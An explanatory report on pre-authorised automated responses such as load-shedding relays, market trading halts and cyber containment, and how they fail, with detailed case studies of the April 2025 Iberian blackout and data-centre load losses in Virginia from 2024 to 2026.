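# Standing automated responses in power grids, financial markets and cyber-defence: what happens when the crisis is of another kind

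## What a standing automated response is and how it can go wrong

A standing automated response is an action that people authorise in advance and that a machine then takes without further approval when a set condition occurs. In power grids, relays cut off some customers when generation runs short. Stock exchanges stop trading after a steep fall in prices, and security software disconnects a computer that an intruder seems to control. Most of these responses follow fixed rules, often little more than a threshold and a timer. The people who authorised them did so months or years earlier, with a particular emergency in mind. A later emergency may trigger the same response but need a different one.

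### The parts

*System Integrity Protection Schemes in the Nordics* (Malmer, Samuelsson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of Nordic grid operators, describes an automatic grid scheme as an input, an output and some logic in between. It is easier to see how a response can fail if we divide it into four parts. The trigger is the condition that sets the response off, either an event (a line trips) or a measurement that crosses a set value. The other three parts are the prescribed action, the prior authority (who approved the action, and within what limits) and the release or reset that ends the response.

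Load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers to balance supply and demand, has all four. When a grid loses generators, the remaining ones slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal value, 60 hertz in North America. *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, a reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), has a version for New England, New York and neighbouring parts of Canada. It requires each large utility to drop about 7% of its load at 59.5 hertz and about 7% more at each of 59.3, 59.1 and 58.9 hertz. The utility must drop another 2 to 3% if the frequency stays below 59.5 hertz for ten seconds. The relays that disconnect the lines may also lock them open. Engineers call this setting a latch, and it keeps the response in force until a person releases it.

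A trading halt needs no such person because it ends after a fixed time. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approved rules that stop trading on every US stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m.

In cyber-defence the usual example is containment, the automatic isolation of a machine, account or network address that an attacker seems to control. If a program on an office laptop starts encrypting files in bulk, the security software cuts all the laptop's connections except the one to the security team. The company authorised this response when it switched the feature on. An analyst reconnects the laptop after examining it.

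A faulty automated response can happen again if people reverse it before diagnosing the cause. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability under NERC, describes a common tendency to re-energise equipment soon after a protective trip, under pressure to restore power and without thorough diagnosis.

### Why people give the authority in advance

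The obvious reason to automate a response is speed. NERC has utilities in the north-east test their load-shedding relays against a frequency that falls by 0.2 hertz per second. At that rate, the frequency drops from the first load-shedding threshold to the fourth in three seconds, which is too little time for control-room operators to confer.

Intruders are slower, but they still leave defenders little time. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, tracks "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to a second system. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) cites an old industry target for security teams: one minute to detect an attack, ten to investigate it and sixty to repair the damage. These goals are not evidence that teams work this fast.

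| What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| A protective relay detects a short circuit and signals a breaker to open | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds |
| Load shedding, from threshold to disconnection (NERC, north-east) | 0.3 seconds for the four main stages |
| An intruder spreads to a second system (CrowdStrike, 2025) | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest |
| A US market-wide trading halt | 15 minutes |
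| A person investigates a security alert (industry target) | 10 minutes |

The trading halt differs from the other automatic actions in the table because its 15 minutes is how long the action lasts. The halt gives people time to use their judgement, whereas load shedding replaces human judgement for the first few seconds.

A second reason to set responses in advance is coordination. In *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), SEC staff argued for reserving trading halts for falls so abrupt that buyers might run out and exchanges might begin to close one by one, each on its own judgement. The heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators had reached a similar view after the crash of October 1987. According to the Chicago Fed, they wanted "pre-established limits", common to all markets and rarely reached, that would let payment and credit systems keep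 pace with a very large fall. In load shedding, fixed percentages similarly settle beforehand how much load each utility gives up, which nobody could negotiate while the frequency was dropping.

### False triggers and missed triggers

A false trigger occurs when the response acts but the emergency it was built for is not happening. A missed trigger occurs when that emergency is happening but the response does not act. Both arise because the machine measures a proxy for the emergency, such as low grid frequency for a shortage of generation, or a falling share index for a market running out of buyers.

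Electric motors can falsely trigger a load-shedding relay. When a factory district loses its transmission line for a moment, the motors keep turning and briefly feed a voltage back into the local wires, with a frequency that falls as they slow down. A shortage of power also lowers the frequency, so the relay may lock out the district's supply just before the line reconnects, even though the grid as a whole had plenty of generation. The remedy is an inhibit, a second condition that blocks the relay whenever voltage is below a set level, since coasting motors typically sustain only a reduced voltage, perhaps 70% of normal.

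In districts with underground cables, voltage stays higher while motors coast, so engineers there have reason to raise the inhibit level. If they raise it too far, it will also block the relay in a real shortage that comes with low voltage. Lowering it reduces that risk but makes the relay more likely to trip when there is no shortage.

NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) defines two terms that protection engineers use for this: dependability is the degree of certainty that a relay will operate correctly, and security is the degree of certainty that it will not operate incorrectly. ("Security" here has nothing to do with hackers.) A relay fails in dependability if it does not act when it should, or acts too slowly. It fails in security if it acts when it should not, or faster than its designers intended.

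A trigger can also become outdated. The first US market-wide halt came on 27 October 1997, when the Dow Jones share index had fallen 350 points. That was a drop of only 4.54%. Falls of that size had already occurred on 11 days since 1945, and the SEC's staff found little sign of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. The trigger was set in points, so it represented a smaller percentage fall as the index rose. The original 1988 trigger was 250 points, according to SEC records, or about 11% of the Dow's level just before the 1987 crash. Regulators had raised it to 350 points by 1997, but it still halted trading too early.

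Such errors can be counted on the grid because NERC collects reports of every "misoperation", meaning a protection system that fails to operate, operates late, or operates when nothing required it. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026), from ReliabilityFirst's counterpart in western North America, lists 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Six of the 53 were missed or slow trips during a real fault. WECC treats these as more serious because the fault stays on the system longer than the design allows and more distant protection has to clear it. Malmer and colleagues, drawing on the literature and one industry respondent, also report that failing to act is generally worse than acting unnecessarily for automatic grid schemes. Designers who accept this will favour dependability and tolerate some false triggers.

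### Mismatched responses and the design basis

In a mismatched response, the trigger is correct and the crisis is real, but the prescribed action does not help or does harm. Isolating a laptop stops an intruder from spreading from it, but does little against one who already has an administrator's password and is working from somewhere else. Load shedding corrects a shortage of generation, but it can make matters worse when voltage is already too high, as it was in the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

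A mismatch originates in the design basis, the set of emergencies for which people planned and tested the response. Better sensors do not fix it, because the sensor was right. The design basis is sometimes expressed as a number. An older continent-wide NERC standard, also titled *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, required planners to design for an imbalance of up to 25%, where the imbalance is load minus generation, divided by load. An area that needs 1,000 megawatts and has 750 left is at that limit.

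A crisis can fall outside the design basis because it is too big, in which case the prescribed action is right but insufficient, or because it is of another kind, in which case more of the same action may do more damage. Crises that are too big are not especially rare. Grid planners typically study the loss of one or two pieces of major equipment, according to WECC, yet the western grid had 14 events with three or more outages in the last quarter of 2025. Two of those events, both part of a single disturbance, involved 18 outages each.

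Misoperation counts are a poor guide to mismatches between a response and the emergency it meets. They measure whether protection worked "as intended". They therefore include relays with wrong settings, the leading cause in WECC's quarter with 17 cases, but would not include a relay that did exactly what its designers intended in an emergency they did not have in mind. ReliabilityFirst's region cut its misoperations from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024, which is real progress on false and missed triggers but almost no evidence about mismatches.

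### Many copies, and people who see the response coming

A response can pass every test on its own and still do damage when thousands of copies act together. The classic case is the stock market crash of 1987. Many funds had adopted "portfolio insurance", a strategy of limiting losses by mechanically selling shares or share-index futures as prices fell. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) found that on 19 October three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and that three sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion in futures. Funds using the strategy assumed that there would be enough buyers, an assumption the task force called an "illusion of liquidity". The market could absorb limited selling, but too many investors tried to sell at once.

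Electricity customers can produce the same effect. Utility Dive reports that data centres in the eastern US grid shed 1.8 gigawatts of demand after a single transmission fault in February 2025. Load shedding depends on simultaneous action, so such action is not a flaw in itself. But load-shedding relays follow one plan, in which someone has added up the total and spread it over stages, while nobody had calculated the total for the portfolio insurers.

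People also change their behaviour because they expect the response. In 1987 aggressive traders anticipated the portfolio insurers' sales and sold first, which pushed prices down and triggered more selling by the insurers. The prospect of a trading halt may have had a similar effect on 27 October 1997. When trading resumed at 3:06 that afternoon after an earlier halt, everyone knew that a 550-point fall would end the session early. The index reached that threshold 24 minutes later. The SEC's staff thought that fear of being locked in may have sped up the selling, a pattern known as the magnet effect. But they called the evidence on the earlier halt mixed, and firms that traded by quantitative models said the approaching threshold had not made them sell more.

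### When does acting pay?

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how false triggers and mismatches weigh against each other. Suppose the trigger has just gone off. Let *p* be the chance that the crisis is real, and *q* the share of real crises that the prescribed action fits. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when it fits, *H* the harm of acting in a real crisis of another kind, and *C* the cost of acting when there is no crisis. Compared with doing nothing, acting pays on average when

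*p* [*qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*] > (1 − *p*)*C*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold, the lowest chance of a real crisis at which the response is worth having:

*p* > *C* / [*C* + *qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*]

This holds as long as *qB* is larger than (1 − *q*)*H*. Otherwise, acting loses on average even when the crisis is certain.

Take *B* = 99 and *C* = 1. If the action fits every real crisis (*q* = 1), the threshold is 1 in 100. A response that goes off falsely almost 99 times out of 100 can still be the right one to install, and a high rate of false triggers is no proof of bad design. Now let some real crises be of another kind, with *H* = 50:

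| Share of real crises the action fits (*q*) | Acting pays if the chance of a real crisis exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 75% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 3.9% |
| 40% | 9.4% |
| 35% | 32% |
| Below about 34% | Never |

The threshold hardly moves at first and then climbs steeply. Past the cut-off of *H* / (*B* + *H*), here 50/149, more certainty about the trigger does not help. For instance, having several sensors vote before a relay acts raises *p* but does not change *q*.

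The formula wrongly treats its five quantities as fixed and known. *H* may grow with the number of copies that act together, and *p* may shift once people start to anticipate the response. Estimating the quantities is a larger problem. Operators can estimate *p* and *C* from their own logs because false triggers are common enough to count. But *B*, *H* and *q* depend on how the action performs in real crises, which are rare, and there is no record for a kind of crisis nobody has yet seen. Few of the operators whom Malmer and colleagues questioned assess risk probabilistically before they install a new scheme, and only one, Energinet of Denmark, reported doing a cost-benefit analysis first.

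## Load shedding in the Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted as long as 16 hours in parts of Spain. Load shedding acted on time in both countries but did not stop the collapse. Engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, but this blackout began with voltage that was too high.

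ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. Its summary of the findings, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), describes the event as the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

### How load shedding stops a fall in frequency

When a grid loses generation, customers keep drawing as much power as before. At first the missing energy comes from the rotation of the remaining generators, which slows them. Their common speed sets the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe, so the frequency falls.

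The speed of the fall depends on the size of the loss and on how much energy the spinning machines store. Engineers express the stored energy as an inertia constant, *H*, the number of seconds for which it could supply the system's full output. If a fraction *d* of the generation goes missing, the frequency at first falls by

50 × *d* / (2*H*) hertz per second

Spain's grid had an inertia constant (*H*) of 2.3 seconds just before the blackout, according to the Spanish government's inquiry report, *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*. If an isolated grid with that value lost 10% of its generation, its frequency would start to fall at about 1.1 hertz per second. Most reserve power stations need seconds or minutes to raise their output, so something else has to balance supply and demand until then.

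Spain's load shedding has eight stages. Relays first disconnect storage plants that are pumping water uphill, at 49.5 and 49.3 hertz, because this doesn't cut off any customers. Customers follow in six blocks, at 49.0, 48.8, 48.6, 48.4, 48.2 and 48.0 hertz. Power stations must stay connected for half an hour at frequencies down to 47.5 hertz. Below that they may disconnect to prevent damage, which worsens the shortage. The relays therefore have to halt the fall in frequency within a range of two hertz.

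Shedding load in stages guards against cutting too much. For example, an isolated region that uses 1,000 megawatts (MW) might lose 120 MW of generation and have six blocks of 50 MW to shed. Shedding two blocks would reduce the shortage to 20 MW, which reserves could cover. If the relays cut all six at once, the region would have 180 MW too much generation, and the frequency would rise sharply.

Load shedding works when the emergency is a shortage of power. On 4 November 2006 the continental European grid broke into three parts. The western part had been importing power, and its frequency fell to about 49 hertz before load shedding stopped the fall by cutting off millions of households. On 24 July 2021 Iberia separated from the rest of Europe for about an hour. According to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) from ACER, the EU agency of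 energy regulators, some customers lost power but the system suffered no major damage.

### From the first trip to the blackout

In the half hour before the 2025 collapse, power flows twice swung rhythmically across the grid, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures also raised the voltage in Iberia, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which draws on the panel's report. By 12:32 the voltage on the main 400-kilovolt (kV) grid had settled below 420 kV, but it then began to climb.

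The table combines the sequence in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) with timings from La Moncloa. "Trip" means to disconnect automatically.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar trips in five provinces |
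| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:22 | The frequency passes all eight load-shedding thresholds |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |
| 12:33:29 | The last power station drops out |

When generators on either side of a border lose synchronism, they no longer turn in step, and power surges back and forth between them. Spain was importing 3,807 MW from France at 12:33:19.6, and less than a second later it was sending 5,587 MW to France, which made its own shortage worse. Relays that detect such swings automatically opened the lines to France, in the kind of emergency they were designed for. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* credits protective devices with keeping the loss of synchronism from spreading deeper into Europe. A small area of south-western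 France had a brief disturbance, but the rest of the continent had no significant one.

### How one trip led to the next

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the local voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. Many Spanish power stations were absorbing reactive power that morning, which held the voltage down. The plants also had relays that disconnected them when the voltage passed a set level, to protect their equipment. When a relay disconnected a plant, the grid lost the plant's output and the plant stopped absorbing reactive power. This raised the voltage at neighbouring plants and triggered more relays.

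These relays are also standing automated responses, installed in large numbers by many owners. Each trip protects a plant, but together the trips brought down the grid. Some relays also acted too early. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements. A few plants disconnected as soon as they measured a high voltage, without the delay that would have let a short spike pass.

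Even with correct protection settings, plants could disconnect at or just above the highest voltage allowed on the grid. Most of Europe runs its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. At the first of two trips in Badajoz, the grid voltage was 435.4 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, though the loss of the plant may already have affected that reading.

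Wind and solar plants contributed to the rise in voltage before they tripped. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. When about 500 MW of large renewable plants reduced output after 12:32:00, they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. Conventional power stations were required to respond to voltage, but they often absorbed less than the grid operator expected. The government's committee found no visible relation between voltage and absorption at one such station in the south.

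### Why cutting load did not fit

By 12:33:20 Iberia was short of generation and its grid voltage was too high. Cutting load relieves a shortage of generation, but it also reduces the current in the power lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

A high-voltage line produces reactive power simply by being energised, because its wires and the ground beneath them behave like the plates of a capacitor. It also absorbs reactive power, in proportion to the square of the current it carries. Take an illustrative 400 kV line, 100 kilometres long, that produces about 60 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) and has a series reactance *X* of 30 ohms. When it carries *P* megawatts at *V* kilovolts, it absorbs roughly

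*X* × (*P* / *V*)² Mvar

| Power carried | Produced | Absorbed | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MW | 60 Mvar | 68 Mvar | Absorbs about 8 Mvar |
| 300 MW | 60 Mvar | 17 Mvar | Produces about 43 Mvar |
| None | 60 Mvar | 0 | Produces 60 Mvar |

Halving the flow turns a line that slightly lowers the voltage into one that raises it. The higher voltage then increases the line's net output of reactive power, which raises the voltage further. If the voltage climbs to 440 kV while the line still carries 300 MW, its production grows to about 73 Mvar and its absorption falls to 14, so the net output rises from 43 to about 59 Mvar.

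The measures against the swings raised the voltage for the same reason. Reducing exports cut the power flowing through the lines, and reconnecting lines spread the remaining power over more of them. In the final minute, when plants in the south-west tripped, the load also fell on some of the lines that had carried their output.

Load shedding reduced the load on the grid further, disconnecting 2,037 MW of pumps, according to La Moncloa. By the third stage, customers connected directly to the transmission grid had lost about 1,402 MW, and relays in local distribution networks cut more. The frequency fell from the first threshold to the last in 1.9 seconds. After the sixth block of customers was disconnected, the fall slowed markedly for about half a second, so the shedding had some of its intended effect. But at 12:33:23, after the frequency had passed every threshold, the voltage in parts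 of the grid was still more than 20% above nominal. At that level, power stations would have kept tripping however many customers the relays had cut.

Load shedding was a mismatched response. It was triggered correctly, since the frequency was falling and generation was short. But high voltage had caused the shortage, and shedding load did nothing to lower the voltage.

Blocking load shedding whenever the voltage was too high, similar to the low-voltage inhibit described in Section 1, probably would not have helped. By the time the frequency reached the first shedding threshold, the missing generation was itself a danger, and without shedding the frequency would have reached 47.5 hertz sooner. The grid needed more equipment to absorb reactive power before the frequency began to fall.

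In the panel's simulations, larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, but Iberia would still have lost synchronism with more inertia from heavier spinning machines. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, also rejects the idea that low inertia or too much renewable energy caused the collapse.

### Did load shedding make the collapse worse?

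The panel found that load shedding and the rest of the defence plans met the applicable requirements, but that the plans were "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse", as quoted in Power Magazine. ENTSO-E's briefing slides list a further loss of reactive power absorption by load and generators among the causes, but do not attribute this loss to load shedding.

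The Spanish government's committee said in its analysis that load shedding probably aggravated the overvoltage, because it removed load from a densely connected grid when demand was low. In its conclusions the committee was slightly more cautious, writing that shedding "may even" have contributed. It also concluded that Spain's automatic defences against a loss of generation failed because they did not match what was happening, not because of their size.

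Others have since repeated the claim with fewer qualifications. *The Iberian Blackout recommendations*, by the German think tank Agora Energiewende, states flatly that load shedding raised the voltage further. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, states as a general rule that shedding tends to worsen an overvoltage and speed up the collapse in grids short of voltage control. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish utilities that own power stations, paid for the EPRI review, and its chapter on defence plans draws on other grids and does not refer specifically to the Iberian event.

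The physics makes it very likely that shedding load raised the voltage, but it is hard to work out by how much without knowing how much load the distribution networks dropped, and where. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, considers that shedding on its own transmission grid worked correctly but says it lacks the information to assess what happened in the distribution networks.

The timing suggests that load shedding was a minor cause of the blackout at most. At 12:33:18.4 one plant tripped at 443.8 kV, above the voltage that Spanish plants must withstand, and the committee considered further trips to be expected from then on. The frequency did not reach the first threshold for shedding pumping load until 1.8 seconds later. Shedding did not start the collapse, which was self-reinforcing by then, but may have hastened it. Nobody has shown that the grid would have survived without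 shedding.

### When the shortage is too large

Load shedding can also fail in the kind of emergency it is designed for. On 4 July 2025 a broken wire disconnected a 400 kV line in the Czech Republic. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the grid dropped unexpectedly, and the remaining lines into the area began to overload. One of them tripped, followed by the last two connections, which cut the area off from the rest of the grid. ENTSO-E found that the gap between load and generation in the area was too large for load shedding to close, and the area collapsed immediately. About a million customers lost power for several hours, according to oEnergetice.cz's *International experts confirm ČEPS analysis*.

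More or faster load shedding would at least have been a step in the right direction in the Czech case, but in Spain it would have unloaded the lines even more. The two cases therefore call for different repairs, though an investigator who knew only that load shedding had operated and that there had been a blackout could not tell them apart.

Rooftop solar panels can make load shedding less effective. A relay usually disconnects a whole neighbourhood, including its solar panels. If the neighbourhood uses 10 MW and its panels generate 4 MW, disconnecting it relieves the grid of only 6 MW. If the panels generate 12 MW on a sunny day, the neighbourhood is supplying 2 MW to the grid, and disconnecting it deepens the shortage by that amount. The expert panel recommended shedding schemes that account for such generation. One option is reverse-power blocking, in which the relay leaves a circuit connected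 while power is flowing out of it. The expert panel meant its recommendation as a general improvement and did not present the problem as a cause of the April collapse.

EPRI describes a five-year international trend of load shedding that disconnects less load than planners expected, and lists local generation among the explanations. Many grid operators used to check how much load they could shed once a year or less, mostly for the hours of peak demand. Some now display this amount live in the control room.

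### The reactors that people switched by hand

Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage. These are large coils that absorb reactive power when operators connect them to the grid. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. Operators had to decide to connect each remaining reactor and then switch it in manually, and they did not have time to do so.

Some of the idle reactors had been in use a few minutes earlier, but operators had disconnected them to raise the voltage when it dipped during the swings after noon. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, mostly of reactors and lines. Operators had also called for another power station to help control voltage in the south, but it needed an hour and a half to start. By the last twenty seconds, events were moving too fast for anyone to react.

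The blackout is poor evidence for less automation, because the automatic load shedding was of little use, while operators had to switch the equipment that addressed the actual problem. Other countries automate this equipment. RTE, the French grid operator, switches about half of its equipment of this type automatically. In Sweden in 2022, a short circuit lasted seven seconds, far longer than normal, and 35 reactors and similar devices switched automatically in quick succession. EPRI credits them with helping to prevent a collapse and keep customers from losing power.

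An automatic scheme might also have disconnected reactors during the voltage dips after noon on 28 April, as the operators did, but it could have reconnected them faster once the voltage rose. EPRI says a key design concern is that the switching must not itself leave the voltage too high or too low. Red Eléctrica objects that reactors, which are either on or off, cannot replace power stations that adjust their absorption continuously. This is a fair point about what Spain should build, but it does not explain why the reactors it already had depended on manual switching.

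EPRI also considers, as a last resort, a special protection scheme (automatic logic that takes a planned action after a specified event) that would disconnect the area with high voltage to save the rest of the grid. EPRI calls such a scheme very risky and hard to design.

### How new was the emergency?

On 22 April, six days before the blackout, high voltage had disconnected generation and large industrial customers in Spain. ENTSO-E's description of the blackout as the first of its kind is true of total collapses on the continental grid, but the underlying problem was less of a surprise. Red Eléctrica explained that in the earlier incident several lines had gone from heavily loaded to almost unloaded within a minute and had begun to act as capacitors. The report that the ministry had requested on that incident arrived shortly before 11 a.m. on 28 April, about an hour and a half before the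 blackout.

At around 10:30 that morning, high voltage had again caused some customers' equipment to disconnect itself, much as data centres do after faults. EPRI thinks this history shows a risk that operators get used to breaches of a limit when earlier breaches did no serious harm.

The European scale for classifying grid incidents is also poorly suited to fast overvoltages, because it counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. Voltage in Spain exceeded the 10% margin for 16 seconds, according to the part of the panel's report that the Spanish blog Gruizlegal (2026) reproduces. The rise therefore did not count as a voltage violation in Spain, even though it helped to black out two countries.

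In April 2026 Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage as well. Planners can no longer treat such blackouts as unprecedented when they decide which emergencies their defences must handle.

### What has changed since

The panel asked grid operators to extend their defence plans to detect and act on fast voltage changes before the existing safeguards fail. It recommended automatic control of shunt reactors and live information on how much load and local generation each circuit carries. It also recommended that grid operators, distribution companies and power producers rehearse emergencies together.

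Other recommendations deal with the trips. Wind and solar plants should adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, and Spain should keep its grid within the European range of 380 to 420 kV. Grid operators should check the settings of the relays that disconnect power stations. Small solar installations should be able to stay connected during a brief rise in voltage (high-voltage ride-through).

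Spain has acted on part of this. PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that Spain updated its voltage-control procedure on 12 June 2025 to let renewable plants help control voltage. Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has also run the grid in what it calls reinforced operation. It schedules more power stations that can control voltage, and solar plants change their output more gradually.

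A company that the government's committee consulted found that voltages were steadier after 28 April than before, even when solar output and conventional generation were the same. The committee thought this might be because solar output changed more gradually, or because plants and networks had begun to comply more fully with existing rules.

These measures make a dangerous rise in voltage less likely, but they do not specify what the automatic defences should do if one occurs. The panel's recommendations on that point are voluntary, and it has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

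## Data centres leaving the grid in Virginia, 2024 to 2026

In Spain, power stations disconnected themselves when the voltage rose too high. Large electricity customers have similar protection. Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, a fault on the transmission grid led data centres across northern Virginia to switch to backup power, and each time the grid suddenly lost at least about 1,500 MW of demand. No blackout followed, but the latest loss, of about 3,800 MW, was two and a half times the size of the first.

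### How a data centre protects itself

A typical server can run for only about 20 milliseconds without power, so data centres place an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the grid and their servers. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review of the first Virginia event, describes how the main types behave. In a battery UPS, power electronics switch the servers to batteries as soon as the grid voltage dips, and back to the grid once the voltage recovers. The batteries need to last only through a short dip or, in an outage, until a diesel generator starts.

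A diesel rotary UPS stores energy in a spinning flywheel instead. When the voltage dips, the flywheel drives a generator that supplies the servers, and a clutch connects a diesel engine before the flywheel runs down. This type is slow to return to the grid, and usually someone has to transfer the load back by hand.

Some data centres also count voltage dips. If a set number occur within a set period, typically three in one minute, the site switches to its backup system and stays on it until a person reconnects the site to the grid. This is probably meant to get the site off the grid before a failing supply gives out completely, since each dip uses some of the battery charge needed while the generators start.

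| Protection | Demand on the grid after one short dip | Demand after three dips in a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Battery UPS | Drops and returns almost at once | Drops and returns each time |
| Diesel rotary UPS | Usually stays off until someone transfers it back | Still off |
| Battery UPS with dip counting | Drops and returns almost at once | Stays off until someone reconnects it |

### Six dips in 82 seconds

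Utilities have their own automated response, which can cause repeated voltage dips. Most short circuits on overhead lines are temporary. When lightning strikes a line, for example, an arc forms, but it dies out once relays disconnect the line. Automatic reclosing then closes the breakers after a set delay, returning the line to service without an operator. If the short circuit is still there, the breakers reopen. After a set number of attempts they lock out, which is another latch. Each failed attempt briefly reconnects the short circuit and lowers the voltage in the surrounding area.

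At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester (a device that diverts surges to earth) failed on a 230 kV line. The fault was permanent, so reclosing could not succeed. The utility had set the line for three attempts, with the two ends acting together the first time and separately after that. NERC's review gives the timing of the dips to the millisecond:

| Seconds after the first dip | Cause | Length of dip |
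|---|---|---|
| 0 | The arrester fails | 42 ms |
| 0.5 | Both ends reclose | 66 ms |
| 15.9 | End A recloses | 58 ms |
| 21.3 | End B recloses | 50 ms |
| 76.2 | End A recloses for the last time | 66 ms |
| 81.7 | End B recloses for the last time | 59 ms |

Voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during the dips, which lasted about a third of a second in total. The grid's protection cleared each one correctly. But at the third dip the grid lost about 1,260 MW of demand, out of about 1,500 MW in all, and it stayed off for hours. NERC found that all of the lost load was data centres, which their own equipment had disconnected. Most of the loss came from the interaction between the reclosing sequence and the rule that counts dips.

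Each rule worked as its owner intended. Reclosing gave the line several chances to recover and then stopped, and the data centres switched to backup power after three dips and kept their servers running. But the fault was permanent, so reclosing was a mismatched response that reconnected the short circuit to the grid five more times. The extra dips caused a false trigger in the data centres, whose supply was otherwise sound.

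A slightly higher limit on dips per minute would have kept these sites connected. By NERC's timings, no 60-second period contained more than four dips, so a site set to disconnect at the fifth dip in a minute would have stayed on the grid. A site set to disconnect at the fourth would have left about five seconds later than the rest.

The utility had less room to adjust. If it had tested the line only from end A, there would have been two fewer dips, but the third would still have come after 15.9 seconds. To stay within a limit of three dips in a minute, the utility would have had to wait at least a minute after the fault before its second attempt. Lines that the first attempt had not restored would then have stayed out of service longer. NERC nevertheless advises grid companies to consider sensitive customers when they configure reclosing.

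The effects on the grid were mild. The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage peaked at 7% above nominal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which produce reactive power. NERC was concerned about the size of the loss because planners have traditionally prepared much less for a sudden, large loss of demand than for a similar loss of generation.

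### A larger loss in July 2026

PJM, the region's grid operator, runs the transmission system in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account of the latest event and preliminary findings from Dominion Energy, the local utility. The event began when a wire pulled out of its sleeve on a 230 kV line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let a connection overheat.

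| Time on 22 July 2026 | Event in Dominion's timeline |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line trips, recloses at once and trips again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Each end recloses and trips |
| 07:56:33 | The grid loses 2,970 MW of demand |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Each end recloses for the last time and locks out |
| 07:57:40 | The grid loses another 1,099 MW |
| 07:59:05 and 07:59:55 | Two reactors go into service to lower the voltage |

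PJM says the first drop raised the voltage, which drove more data centres to their backup supplies and caused the second drop. Overvoltage trips in Spain also set off further trips, but in Virginia the process stopped after the second round. Capacitor banks disconnected automatically because of the high voltage, operators took further measures, and nearby power stations absorbed more reactive power. PJM also cut generation quickly and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 allowed by the NERC standard. Customers had returned their load to the grid within half an hour.

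The published figures do not match exactly. The two drops total 4,069 MW, but load in Dominion's area fell by 3,869 MW between 7:56 and 7:57, and PJM's total load fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205. *Large Load Risk*, an article by Henry from the Texas regional reliability body, puts the loss at roughly 3,000 MW, close to the first drop alone. Some load may have returned between the two drops, and the measurements cover different areas and moments. By any of these figures except Henry's, Dominion's area lost more than a fifth of its load in about a minute and a half.

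The timings are also hard to reconcile. PJM recorded its lower load figure at 7:56:45, almost a minute before the second drop in Dominion's timeline. That drop came ten seconds after the last reclosing attempt, so a final voltage dip may have contributed to it in addition to the high voltage.

The evidence so far does not settle whether the data centres counted dips again. The reclosing attempts followed almost the same rhythm as in 2024, and Dominion logged the first drop three seconds after the fourth dip, which would fit. But PJM gives the likely cause only as "voltage ride-through performance", meaning how well the sites stay connected during a disturbance. The load also came back much sooner than in 2024, which may suggest otherwise, although staff can release a latch quickly if they are on site and paying attention.

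### February 2025 and the events in Texas

Between the two events, on 17 February 2025, data centres in the same area dropped about 1,500 MW of load, according to *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* from the grid operator's news service, PJM Inside Lines. Utility Dive reported 1,800 MW for that month.

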